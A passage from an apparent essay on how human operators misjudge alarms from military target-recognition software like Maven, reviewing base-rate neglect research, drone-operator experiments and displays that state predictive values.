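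In June 2026, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which develops Maven, claimed that the software lets America act "with great precision" (Asianet Newsable, *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*). He seems to have meant "precision" in the everyday sense and not as a predictive value, since he went on to mention low loss of life and few casualties. In September, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, listed new uses for Maven in logistics, supply and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). As reported, neither statement includes a prevalence or any measure of accuracy, such as a predictive value or a hit rate.

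Critics have no error rate either. Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. But civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes a commander orders, where they fall and which weapons the crews use, so a rise in deaths does not show that the software misidentified more people. A strike on a correctly identified fighter can kill civilians nearby, and the military may record a farmer killed by mistake as a fighter. To separate these causes, Shabibi would have needed to know which strikes began with a Maven alarm, and the military has classified even the number of such strikes.

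## Whether people neglect the base rate

Few published accuracy figures include the prevalence of targets. An operator who knew it would still have to combine it with the hit rate and the false alarm probability, and people who try this on paper usually overestimate the chance that an alarm is correct. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. An operator on shift, however, receives alarms one after another, and some may soon prove false. In experiments that reproduce these conditions, people often end up ignoring the alarms.

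### Two mistakes, one wrong answer

Someone who thinks a launcher alarm is almost certainly right may have ignored prevalence and treated launchers and other vehicles as equally common. Or they may have mistaken the hit rate for the predictive value.

A person's answer often doesn't reveal which mistake they made. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of targets and 80% of non-targets, and 15% of contacts are targets. A person who ignores prevalence starts from even odds, multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A person who mistakes the hit rate for the probability that a flagged contact is a target also says 80%. The two mistakes give different answers only when the detector's miss rate differs from its false alarm rate.

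| System | Correct answer | Answer if one ignores prevalence | Answer if one inverts the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right about 80% of each | 41% | 80% | 80% |
| Cargo scanner | 15% | 95% | 90% |
| Launcher software | 14% | 99% | 80% |

Which error an operator makes matters for training. Suppose engineers discover that the launcher software's false alarm probability is 5%, not 0.5%, which cuts the true predictive value from 14% to under 2%. An operator who ignores prevalence lowers the estimate from 99% to 94%. An operator who mistakes the hit rate for the predictive value keeps the estimate at 80%, because the hit rate hasn't changed. A reminder that launchers are rare could help the first operator, but it may not help the second, who believes the hit rate is already the answer.

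### The classic problems

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a file on engineers and lawyers. One group heard that the file covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group heard the reverse. On average, the first group put the chance that each person was an engineer at 50%, and the second group put it at 55%.

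The two groups' answers should have been much further apart. The prior odds of an engineer were 30 to 70 in the first group and 70 to 30 in the second, so the second group's odds were 5.4 times the first's. If 50% was the right answer for the first group, the second should have said about 84%.

One sketch contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, and the typical answer was 50% in both groups. With no sketch, people correctly gave their group's base rate, 30% or 70%, so even an uninformative description was enough to make them neglect it.

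The problem in Kahneman and Tversky's study didn't include a hit rate, so participants couldn't have mistaken one for a positive predictive value. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judged by resemblance, asking how much the person sounded like an engineer. An operator could easily judge a blurred shape the same way, by how much it looks like a launcher.

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 said 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

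Two different mistakes lead to an answer of 95%. Someone who starts from even odds and assumes that the test never misses gets 1 / 1.05, or about 95%. Someone who inverts the probability reads "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of positive results come from healthy people" and subtracts 5% from 100%. The study can't show how many doctors made each mistake.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1980) studied a problem with the same numbers as the detector in the top row of the table. In a city where 85% of taxis are blue and 15% are green, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi was green. The probability that the taxi was green is 41%, but the most common answer was 80%.

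Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people rank information by how relevant it seems and rely on the most relevant piece. The witness's report seems more relevant than the make-up of the city's fleet because it concerns this taxi rather than taxis in general. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the story so that the two firms were the same size but one caused 85% of the accidents, the typical answer fell from 80% to 60%. The arithmetic was identical, but the base rate now seemed related to the cause of the accident. This fits the operator's objection that one vehicle in a timber yard has nothing to do with thousands of buses elsewhere.

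### Underweighted or ignored?

Koehler argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had overstated these results. On his reading of the experiments, people almost always give the base rate some weight. They give it more weight when they have learned it from experience, when they trust it, and when the problem uses counts instead of percentages.

Even the study of engineers and lawyers partly supports him. The two groups' estimates differed by five percentage points, which was too much to put down to chance, so people had not ignored the base rate altogether. But Bayes' rule requires a gap about seven times as large.

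For rare targets, underweighting the base rate can produce a large error, much as ignoring it does. Suppose an operator gives the launcher's prior odds half their proper weight. This means halving the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as taking their square root, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 32. Multiplying by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 160 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%, when the correct figure is 14%. The operator would have to give the base rate almost three-quarters of its proper weight to bring the estimate down to 50%.

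According to Koehler, people who learn a base rate from experience may handle it better than people who read it in a sentence. This point is more useful here because an operator could see hundreds of alarms in a month.

### The threat evaluators who were too sure

The US Air Force funded an early test that used a military task and gave participants plenty of practice. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, trained four students at Ohio State University to act as threat evaluators. A computer simulated an imaginary country called Aggressor, whose forces gathered in groups near its borders. For each group, the evaluators received 25 kinds of data, including data on artillery, supplies and air support, and divided a probability of 1 among eight hypotheses about Aggressor's intentions.

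The evaluators also estimated how probable each piece of data would be under each hypothesis. A computer applied a version of Bayes' rule to these estimates, so the experimenters could compare each evaluator's overall judgment with what their own estimates implied.

Most earlier research suggested that people would be too cautious. In a simple experiment by Ward Edwards, people watched poker chips being drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. Their estimates were consistently less extreme than Bayes' rule required. Schum's evaluators also gave the correct hypothesis less probability than Bayes' rule did at first, but they caught up after about 15 sessions, or 90 groups.

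In a second experiment, the evaluators gave the correct hypothesis an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 from the formula. Yet the hypothesis they rated most probable was right about 56% of the time, as was the one the formula rated most probable. Schum and colleagues concluded that the evaluators had given higher probabilities than the data justified.

This was not base-rate neglect, because the experimenters had made each of the eight hypotheses true equally often and had told the evaluators to treat them as equally likely.

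The scoring is the likely cause, as Schum and colleagues recognised. An evaluator's score for each group was the probability placed on the correct hypothesis, with no penalty for mistakes. Someone who thinks one hypothesis is 60% likely and another 40% likely can expect a score of 0.52 for reporting those figures (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.60 for reporting 100% on the likelier one. The evaluators may therefore have been less certain than they claimed. They also found it difficult to spread a probability over eight hypotheses, and in the first experiment two of the four evaluators were still discarding at least eight kinds of data after 28 sessions.

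A targeting unit could create the same pressure. If superiors praise crews for confident calls that turn out right and seldom hear about those that turn out wrong, crews have a reason to overstate their certainty even when they understand the base rate.

### Learning from one alarm after another

Someone who learns how each alarm turned out can estimate the predictive value directly from the share that were true, without needing Bayes' rule.

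People do seem to keep such a count. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), a study of computer-security alarms, cites 1995 work by Getty and colleagues and by Bliss and colleagues in which people responded more slowly to alarms from unreliable systems. They were probably slower because they took time to check.

Bliss and colleagues also found that most people match their responses to the alarm's reliability, acting on about a quarter of alarms when a quarter are true and on about three-quarters when three-quarters are. Just under 10% of their participants instead ignored every alarm from a system that was right 25% of the time, or obeyed every alarm from one that was right 75% of the time, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's (2024) dissertation on how people use fallible warning systems.

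Matching shows that people have noticed the predictive value, but it is a poor way to use it. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person who acts on every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who acts on a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). With the launcher software, matching would mean checking about 16 of the 116 alarms and finding perhaps two of the 16 launchers, even though checking every alarm was worth the drone's time.

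Manzey and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant. They kept the quality of the alarm system the same and changed only how often the plant had a fault, which varied the alarm's predictive value from 0.10 to 0.90. The alarm properties Schuler reports imply that it caught about 80% of faults and went off in about 40% of normal cases, so the prevalence of faults must have ranged from about 5% to over 80%.

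When participants could not check an alarm, most either acted on at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. They ignored that many only where half the alarms or fewer were true. When participants could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring them when another task kept them busier.

These results are hard to reconcile with the matching that Bliss and colleagues found, but a group average can look like matching even when no individual matches. If 30% of people act on every alarm and the other 70% act on none, the group acts on 30% of alarms on average.

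### How quickly behaviour changes

Schuler's own experiment tracked this learning as it happened. He had 125 university students play drone operators in 100 ten-second trials. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while software announced whether a second display, with four images, contained a threat. They could accept or reject the announcement without checking it, or switch displays and look. Nobody told them how reliable the software was, but they got feedback after every trial.

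The software again caught 80% of threats and raised alarms on 40% of harmless trials. Schuler varied the prevalence of threats across groups from 10% to 50%, which gave five predictive values. The table compares how each group responded to alarms in the first 25 trials and in the last 25.

| Predictive value | Accepted unchecked, first and last quarter | Rejected unchecked, first and last quarter | Checked, first and last quarter |
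|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 26%, 6% | 8%, 36% | 66%, 59% |
| 0.33 | 32%, 18% | 5%, 28% | 63%, 54% |
| 0.46 | 15%, 29% | 0%, 5% | 85%, 65% |
| 0.57 | 30%, 53% | 5%, 7% | 65%, 40% |
| 0.67 | 34%, 54% | 2%, 2% | 65%, 44% |

In the first quarter of the session, students with the least reliable alarms accepted them unchecked almost as often as students with the most reliable alarms. By the last quarter, students with the least reliable alarms accepted 6% unchecked, and those with the most reliable accepted 54%. The first group saw only 44 alarms in the whole session, eight of them true, so most of this change came from a few dozen examples.

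The group with a predictive value of 0.18 reported the same average trust in the software, 48 out of 100, in the first quarter and the last. A commander who asked operators whether they trusted the system would have missed the change.

Many students still checked alarms more often than the scoring justified. A correct answer about the threat was worth up to 5 points, but students earned about 4 fewer points from the joystick task on trials when they checked. At a predictive value of 0.18, accepting an alarm unchecked earned about 0.9 points on average (0.18 × 5), rejecting it earned about 4.1, and checking it earned about 1, so ignoring the alarms was the best strategy. Students who missed a threat lost out on at most 5 points, which is far less serious than missing a real launcher, so their willingness to ignore alarms partly reflects the scoring.

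Other laboratories have found changes in the same direction. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people handled an alarm system while also doing a second task. In the 12 that measured how often people accepted alarms without checking them, this rate rose by about seven points for every ten-point rise in predictive value. Checking fell by about five points, but only three articles measured it. The two lines crossed near a predictive value of 70%, and below that people tended to check alarms more often than they accepted them unchecked. These figures are averages over whole sessions and combine people who had just begun with people who had already learned.

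People can also give too little weight to a good alarm. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to spot the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it. With the better cues, a student who always followed the cue would have been right about 92% of the time. By the end, the students' ability to tell targets from non-targets corresponded to only about 88% accuracy, even though they had both the cue and the image.

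False alarms also made people trust the system less when it gave no alarm. In two groups, the green cue (no alarm) was right 90% of the time, but the red cue (alarm) was right 95% of the time in one group and only 75% in the other. The group with the less reliable red cue made no measurable use of the green one. Operators who have learned to doubt a system's alarms may therefore also search the contacts it did not flag. However, Wiczorek and colleagues made the system's mistakes on both cues equally easy to see, which is rarely the case in the field.

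### Missing targets because they are rare

An operator who searches those other contacts faces a further difficulty, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a task roughly like airport bag screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

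The intrusion-alarm study cites a similar result from computer security. In an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these emails became rarer. The effect appeared when only about 1% of emails were malicious.

Base-rate neglect seems the wrong name for this, since the searchers have learned the base rate and act on it. They give up sooner on each image and want more evidence before they report a target. Wanting more evidence is consistent with Bayes' rule, because weak evidence of a rare thing is usually wrong. It makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but not if a miss lets a bomb onto an aircraft.

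Target recognition software splits the operator's work into two searches with very different prevalences. About one in seven of the 116 contacts with a launcher alarm is a launcher, compared with about one in 5,000 of the 19,884 contacts without one. If the laboratory results carry over, a person should be fairly good at finding the launchers among the alarms and very poor at finding the four that the software missed. Asking a crew to check the contacts without alarms would then add little protection.

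The prevalence of real threats in training can also affect how well people judge alarms. In a study by Dutt and colleagues (2012), which the intrusion-alarm paper also describes, people learned to judge security alarms from a set in which either 52% or 12% were real threats. Both groups then judged a set with 32%. The group trained at 52% caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had seen enough real threats to learn what one looks like. Training at realistic prevalence therefore has a drawback, because crews may see hardly any targets in a whole course.

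### Overrating alarms and ignoring them

Doctors given a written problem answered 95% when the correct probability was 2%. Students working at a screen, where alarms had a positive predictive value of 18%, came to ignore a third of the alarms without looking. These findings are compatible if people's attitude to base rates can vary.

The doctors had to work out the predictive value from other numbers, while the students could observe it directly. Experience therefore spares people the calculation more than it teaches them to account for the base rate. A student who has learned that most alarms are false may still not know why, and might well get the taxi problem wrong. In the first quarter of Schuler's experiment, before the students had much experience, they made little distinction between good alarms and bad ones, which fits this explanation.

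A person who learns how often alarms are right by counting outcomes learns it only for the place where they counted. For example, an operator might spend a month in the region with 2,000 launchers, where 95% of alarms are right, and then move to the region with 20, where that figure is far too high. An operator who understood prevalence could correct it on the first day using only an estimate of how many launchers the new region holds, while one who had only counted outcomes would have to start counting again.

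People do adjust to changes in a system's accuracy, but unevenly. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which people classified underwater vessels with the help of software whose accuracy changed partway through. Their use of the software increased slowly when its accuracy rose from 55% to 95%, and fell by a larger amount when its accuracy dropped from 95% to 55%.

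The slow recovery could be a serious problem outside the laboratory. In these experiments, the screen shows whether an alarm was right even if the person ignored it, but an operator in the field who dismisses an alarm usually doesn't find out. An operator who moves from the region with 20 launchers to the region with 2,000 and keeps dismissing alarms may never discover that nearly all of them are now right. Dismissing alarms can be disastrous, as in 1987, when missiles hit an American warship whose crew had silenced its radar warning.

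An operator can also give up on a useful system because of early bad luck. If the predictive value is 14%, the first ten launcher alarms have a 23% chance of all being false. A crew that starts this way might conclude that the software never works.

### What a strike operator finds out

Schuler's students learned the correct answer seconds after each decision, while the Air Force evaluators learned it at the next session. The evaluators needed about 90 cases to match the formula, though their task was also much harder.

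The intrusion-alarm experiment gave participants no feedback, which the researchers considered realistic for security analysts. Each of the 51 volunteers saw 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half the alarms were real threats in the first group, and seven of the 50 were in the second. The second group's alarms therefore had a predictive value of 14%, the same as the launcher software's. The participants decided which alarms to pass on to a senior analyst. The median share of real threats among the alarms they passed on was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, and the second group took about 40% longer.

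Most of the drop in the share of passed-on alarms that were real comes from prevalence rather than worse judgment. The averages in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* imply that the half-and-half group passed on 78% of real threats and about 28% of false alarms. Someone who judged seven threats and 43 false alarms the same way would pass on about five threats and 12 false alarms, so only about 31% of the alarms they passed on would be real. The group that faced this mix passed on 69% of threats and about 23% of false alarms. It may have been slightly stricter, but the difference in threats caught was not statistically significant. Without feedback, people seem to have adjusted very little to a predictive value of 14%. One of them wrote that they had passed on many more alarms than seemed to deserve it, so that no threat would go unnoticed.

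Strike operators probably fall between the analysts and Schuler's students, but closer to the analysts. A contact they dismiss drives away, and if they strike one, a fire may destroy the evidence, so damage assessors may have little more to go on than the video that prompted the strike. If the survivor of the Barisha raid was right that the dead were farm labourers, anyone in the chain who relied on the official account learned the wrong lesson from that strike.

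Inaccurate feedback can be worse than none. If a unit records unidentified wrecks as launchers, a crew that learns perfectly from those records will come to trust the alarms far too much.

Approval from superiors can also look like feedback. The artillery targeter who got into the habit of clicking "accept" may have learned from good results, as Schuler's students did when most alarms were true. But the targeter could also have formed the habit because superiors routinely approved the choices, whether or not the contacts were targets. Katrina Manson's account doesn't establish which happened.

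Exercises give prompt and accurate feedback because the organisers know where they put every target. They also tend to contain far too many targets. On a range where half the vehicles were launchers, a crew could go through 100 alarms without seeing a false one. It would then have good reason to trust the screen when it arrived in a region where six out of seven alarms are false.

Misses are even harder to learn from. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Schuler describes, people cut their unchecked acceptance of alarms by about a quarter when predictive value fell from 90% to 70%. They cut their trust in silence by the same amount when negative predictive value fell only from 98% to 93%. They were very sensitive to misses, but the experiment showed them each one. A strike operator usually hears of a missed launcher only if it fires and somebody traces it back to the scan.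 Operators in the field may therefore trust the system's silence more than laboratory results suggest.

### From students to trained crews

Most of these participants were students, working for small payments or course credit. Schuler's participants made decisions for about 17 minutes in total. No lives depended on these decisions, and no officer was waiting for an answer.

Professional training does little to stop people from neglecting the base rate in written problems. Many of the Harvard participants were qualified doctors whose job included reading test results. Military crews may do better if their instructors teach them Bayes' rule, which they don't learn from using a sensor.

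Experience is also likely to change soldiers' behaviour in the same direction as it did in the experiments. Unchecked compliance rose with predictive value in a dozen articles with different tasks, and it would be surprising if soldiers were indifferent to whether an alarm is usually right. The rates of accepting, checking and ignoring alarms are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the consequences of each choice, which the experimenters set through their scoring rules. A crew that expected a launcher to fire on its own base would presumably keep checking alarms that Schuler's students learned to ignore.

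Some participants were closer to trained crews. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested student pilots, who steered while an alert with 75% accuracy warned them of other aircraft. The pilots did better when false alarms outnumbered misses four to one than when the two were equal. Hazards were far more frequent than in a real flight, but the result suggests that people who know why a system errs on the side of caution may tolerate false alarms.

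Laboratory tasks differ from field work most in prevalence. An experimenter who has a volunteer for an hour can't wait for an event that happens once in 1,000 contacts, so targets are much more common in the laboratory. The lowest prevalence in Schuler's experiment was 10%, a hundred times that of the launchers. At the launchers' prevalence, his software would have raised about 500 false alarms for every true one, and an operator could work several shifts without seeing a correct alarm.

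## Displays that state the predictive value

Few operators could work out that a launcher alarm has a 14% chance of being right. Learning this by counting would take dozens of alarms and an accurate report of how each turned out. A designer can calculate the figure beforehand and show it on the screen. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared this approach with two other ways of describing the same detector, and is the most informative experiment on the question. A University of Toronto group working for the Canadian military had earlier tried the idea on a simulated rifle.

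### What "unknown" is worth

Engineers have built a rifle attachment that sends a laser signal to the person in the sights. If that person has a working transponder on the helmet, it replies, and the shooter sees "friend". Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of the Canadian project, explains that the device cannot identify anyone without a working transponder. If no reply comes, the shooter sees "unknown", and the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade with a broken transponder.

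In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked participants to tell friend from foe with the help of a simulated identification aid. The aid's "friend" responses were always correct, as Du and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, so only its "unknown" responses could mislead participants. The aid was either 67% or 80% reliable, and the experimenters told half of the participants how reliable it was.

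Du and colleagues classify this figure as a positive predictive value, the share of "unknown" readings that come from enemies. Every enemy produces an "unknown" reading, so the misleading readings all come from friends the aid failed to recognise. If half the soldiers in the simulation had been enemies, the figure would be 67% for an aid that missed half of the friends and 80% for one that missed a quarter.

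Like any predictive value, the figure depends on how common enemies are. If nobody in a village of 200 has a transponder and four are fighters, the aid would show "unknown" for all 200, and the reading would have a predictive value of 2%.

### Measuring reliance by readiness to shoot

Wang and colleagues could not measure reliance on the aid just by counting how often people agreed with it, because participants could see the soldier as well as the reading. Someone who shot at an "unknown" might have recognised an enemy uniform without considering the aid.

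So they used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell enemies from friends, from response bias, how ready the person is to shoot when unsure. Bryant explains that both are calculated from the share of enemies and the share of friends that the participant shoots. Once the experimenter has set the proportion of enemies and the penalty for each mistake, there is also a best possible bias. The difference between that and the participant's own bias shows whether the participant relies on the aid too much or too little.

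The best bias follows from the rule for striking a launcher in Douer and Meyer's model. Suppose that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad. When 67% of "unknown" soldiers are enemies, the odds are 2 to 1 that any one of them is an enemy, so the participant should shoot unless what they see is more than twice as likely with a friend as with an enemy. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the threshold rises to four times as likely.

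Suppose someone with no leaning either way would shoot 84% of enemies and 16% of friends. At a predictive value of 67%, they should shoot about 91% of the enemies marked "unknown" and 26% of the friends marked "unknown". At 80%, the shares rise to 95% and 38%. But the better aid marks fewer friends "unknown", so with the half-and-half mix above, the share of all friends shot would drop from about 13% to under 10%.

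The decision to fire depends as much on the costs of each error as on the predictive value. If shooting a friend counted nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, the same person at 80% should hold fire unless the evidence was more than twice as probable from an enemy as from a friend. Researchers' judgments of whether someone's reliance is "appropriate" therefore depend on the costs they chose.

Bryant describes the results without giving effect sizes. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and those who knew its true reliability trusted and used it more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief and reliance were not closely related, so correcting someone's belief about the aid may not be enough to change how much they rely on it.

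Justin Hollands, one of the three researchers, described a related finding in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Participants who knew about the bias of an automated targeting aid were more likely to identify targets in line with it, rather than correct for it. Hollands added that people detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. Still, following an aid's bias makes sense only when the bias suits the mix of targets and the consequences of mistakes.

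People tend to shift their response bias toward an aid's diagnosis by less than they should, according to earlier research that *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's discrimination. People's reluctance to use an aid was nearly right for the 60% aid, but it lost them some of the benefit of the other two.

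This works against base-rate neglect, which makes people overrate an alarm. Stating the predictive value could correct either mistake, because that value already combines the prevalence with the evidence from the alarm.

### Pies, meshes and graded alarms

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond identity*, tested four ways of displaying the aid's reliability in the same kind of combat identification task. Two displays used a pie chart and two used a random mesh. In each pair, one display integrated the reliability with the identification and the other showed them separately.

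Du and colleagues report that with the integrated displays and the mesh, people relied on the aid more appropriately and were better at telling friends from enemies. Bryant, describing what appears to be the same test or an early version of it, attributes the better reliance to integration and the better sensitivity to a graphic that degraded as reliability fell.

The gain in sensitivity is a little surprising, because a single figure that applies to every "unknown" doesn't help people tell one "unknown" soldier from another. It should change only how ready they are to shoot. Perhaps the reliability varied from soldier to soldier, or perhaps the mesh was easier to read than the pie and left people more attention for the target. The gain from integration is easier to understand. On a screen like Maven's, where a yellow box marks each contact, an integrated display would change the box itself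 instead of adding a number in a corner.

Graded alarms also convey predictive value, but more coarsely. They have two or more levels, such as "warning" for a probable target and "caution" for a possible one. In the experiments that Du and colleagues reviewed, people generally trusted and followed the stronger alert more.

The launcher software could have such levels. In the version without look-alikes, 12 launchers and 10 other vehicles score 0.97 or more, while 4 launchers and 90 other vehicles score between 0.90 and 0.97. A "warning" for the higher range would be right 55% of the time and a "caution" for the lower range 4% of the time, which is far more useful than a single figure of 14% for both. With 60 crane lorries on the roads, the two levels would be right 20% and 7% of the time. The words on the screen would be the same in both cases, so an operator would need the percentages too.

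### One detector described in three ways

Du and colleagues recruited 61 university students and excluded one whose tracking was exceptionally poor. The remaining 60 did the same kind of drone task as Schuler's students, steering with a joystick and watching for threats in four photographs on a separate display. They had to stop steering to look at the photographs, and each switch between displays took half a second.

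A detector helped the students with the photographs. If it registered a threat, it displayed a red "Danger" alert and spoke the word. Otherwise it stayed silent. The threat was a person, and the students did not have to decide whether the person was friend or foe. As in Schuler's experiment, they could follow the detector without looking, and they got feedback after every trial.

Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, in varying order. In each set of 50, 15 trials contained a threat, a prevalence of 30%.

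| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker detector | 13 | 2 | 11 | 24 |
| Stronger detector | 14 | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The three groups of 20 students differed only in what they knew about the detectors. One group saw the positive and negative predictive values. Another saw the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of harmless trials on which the detector gives no alarm. The third saw the overall accuracy, the share of all trials on which the detector was right. These figures stayed on the screen throughout. Before starting, each student had to correctly calculate their group's type of figure from an example. None of the students were told the prevalence.

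The table shows what each group had on its screen and how often its members followed the detector without looking at the photographs.

| Detector | Shown on screen | Figure a student might apply to alarms | Alarms accepted unchecked | Figure a student might apply to silence | Silence accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Predictive values | 54% | 18% | 92% | 84% |
| Weaker | Overall accuracy | 74% | 32% | 74% | 47% |
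| Weaker | Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% | 33% | 69% | 38% |
| Stronger | Predictive values | 78% | 48% | 97% | 91% |
| Stronger | Overall accuracy | 90% | 58% | 90% | 80% |
| Stronger | Hit and correct rejection rates | 93% | 55% | 89% | 60% |

Seeing the predictive values clearly affected how often students checked when the detector was silent. With the weaker detector, the group that saw them left 84% of silent trials unchecked, compared with 38% in the hit-rate group and 47% in the accuracy group, and both differences were well beyond chance. With the stronger detector, only the difference from the hit-rate group was well beyond chance.

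The weaker detector missed two threats in 50 trials, so looking at the photographs on every silent trial could raise a student's detection accuracy by at most four percentage points. All three groups had accuracies between 84% and 86% with the weaker detector and between 90% and 91% with the stronger one. But checking left less time for steering. Out of a possible 15 points per trial for both tasks, the predictive-value group averaged 11.0 with the weaker detector and 12.2 with the stronger one. The hit-rate group averaged 9.9 and 11.4. The accuracy group also scored higher than the hit-rate group and did about as well as the predictive-value group.

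### Did the hit-rate group read its figures backwards?

Du and colleagues attribute the poor result for hit rates to the effort needed to use them. The student would have to estimate the prevalence and then apply Bayes' rule while steering.

The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that students may have taken whatever figure was on the screen as the chance that the detector was right on that trial. The weaker detector's correct rejection rate was 69%. Someone who took this to mean that 69% of silent trials were safe would want to check many of them, and the hit-rate group did. For both detectors, the higher the figure that seemed to apply to silent trials, the less often the group checked them. Responses to alarms fit this pattern less closely, but for both detectors the group with the lowest figure accepted the fewest alarms.

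This would again be the confusion of P(alarm | target) with P(target | alarm), here in people who had just practised calculating the first. The data can't prove this explanation, because students who gave up on the figures altogether might also have checked more. If it is right, it is a good argument for displaying the predictive value, since that is the one figure people can safely read as the probability of a target given an alarm.

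### Alarms, trust and the scoring

The evidence is weaker for alarms. Students who saw that the weaker detector's alarms were right only 54% of the time accepted 18% of them without checking, compared with 33% in the hit-rate group. This is the desired direction, but across both detectors the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The experiment may have missed an effect of the display on alarms, because the groups were small and the students within them varied a great deal. Going by the published standard errors, the true difference between these two groups could be anywhere from about 35 percentage points fewer alarms accepted to 5 points more. An experiment would need roughly 65 people per group, instead of 20, to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference.

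Du and colleagues judged the students against the predictive values, holding that a person whose alarms are right 54% of the time should accept about 54% of them. Earlier experiments had found this kind of matching, and it earns less than a consistent policy. The weaker detector's silences were right 92% of the time, so leaving them unchecked already earned about 4.6 of the 5 points for detection, and checking could add at most 0.4. In a pilot, tracking scores fell from 8.8 to 5.1 when students had to do both tasks. On those figures, the best policy was never to check a silence, and checking an alarm was hardly worthwhile either.

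The students checked alarms anyway. Some told the researchers that steering was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs. Checking was a mistake in the game, but an operator with a launcher alarm is right to look again. Low acceptance could also mean either that students checked the alarm or that they dismissed it without looking, which are opposite outcomes for a launcher alarm.

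Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Du and colleagues suggest that a single rating scale may have been too crude, or that students rated the detector on its performance, which was the same for everyone. The ratings did not reflect the difference in how the groups responded when the detector was silent, much as those in Schuler's experiment did not reflect the change in behaviour. Trust ratings seem to be a weak guide to behaviour among professionals too. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) ran a 2026 experiment with 17 military aviators, whose automation was 70% or 90% reliable, and found that self-reported trust alone did not predict how much they used it.

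### How long the advantage lasts

A student who has seen that the weaker detector stayed silent 26 times and was right 24 of those times has little need for a display showing 92%. Feedback could therefore have eventually taught all three groups the same thing, and an average over 50 trials would not show it.

Schuler split these data into halves to see how behaviour changed, and ran a new experiment with frequencies. He concludes from both that people used the feedback to adjust to alarms and to silence separately, and that they gave up some accuracy in finding threats to focus more on steering. People with information about the detector's reliability adjusted slightly faster than those without it.

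A slightly faster start is a modest benefit when people learn the right answer within seconds. It could help a strike operator much more, because the operator may never find out what a dismissed contact was, and the displayed figure may be the only reliable information about the alarms. But Du and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, so their experiment can't show whether people keep believing a displayed figure when nothing confirms it. An operator who has just seen ten true alarms in a row might well stop believing a displayed predictive value of 14%.

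### Sonar rings and four drones

Not every display of this kind has helped. *Visualizing probability of detection to aid sonar operator performance* (Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people viewed simulated sonar returns and judged whether a target was present. Rings on the display indicated how likely a target was. According to Du and colleagues, the rings did not seem to make people better at distinguishing targets from noise.

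One reason not to draw strong conclusions from this is that a good display can improve decisions without improving discrimination, if it makes people appropriately more or less willing to report a target. Du and colleagues mention only the effect on discrimination.

The other concerns what the rings stood for. Du and colleagues describe them as showing the likelihood of a target given a return, which is a predictive value. The title of the sonar paper refers to "probability of detection", the engineers' name for the hit rate. If the title is the better description, the rings showed the probability of a return given a target, when an operator judging a return needs the probability of a target given that return. The failure would then be consistent with the poor performance of Du's hit-rate group and with an earlier result from Bagheri and Jamieson (2004). They told people that an automatic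 monitor caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults and found no sign that this helped, although their comparison was with people in a previous study.

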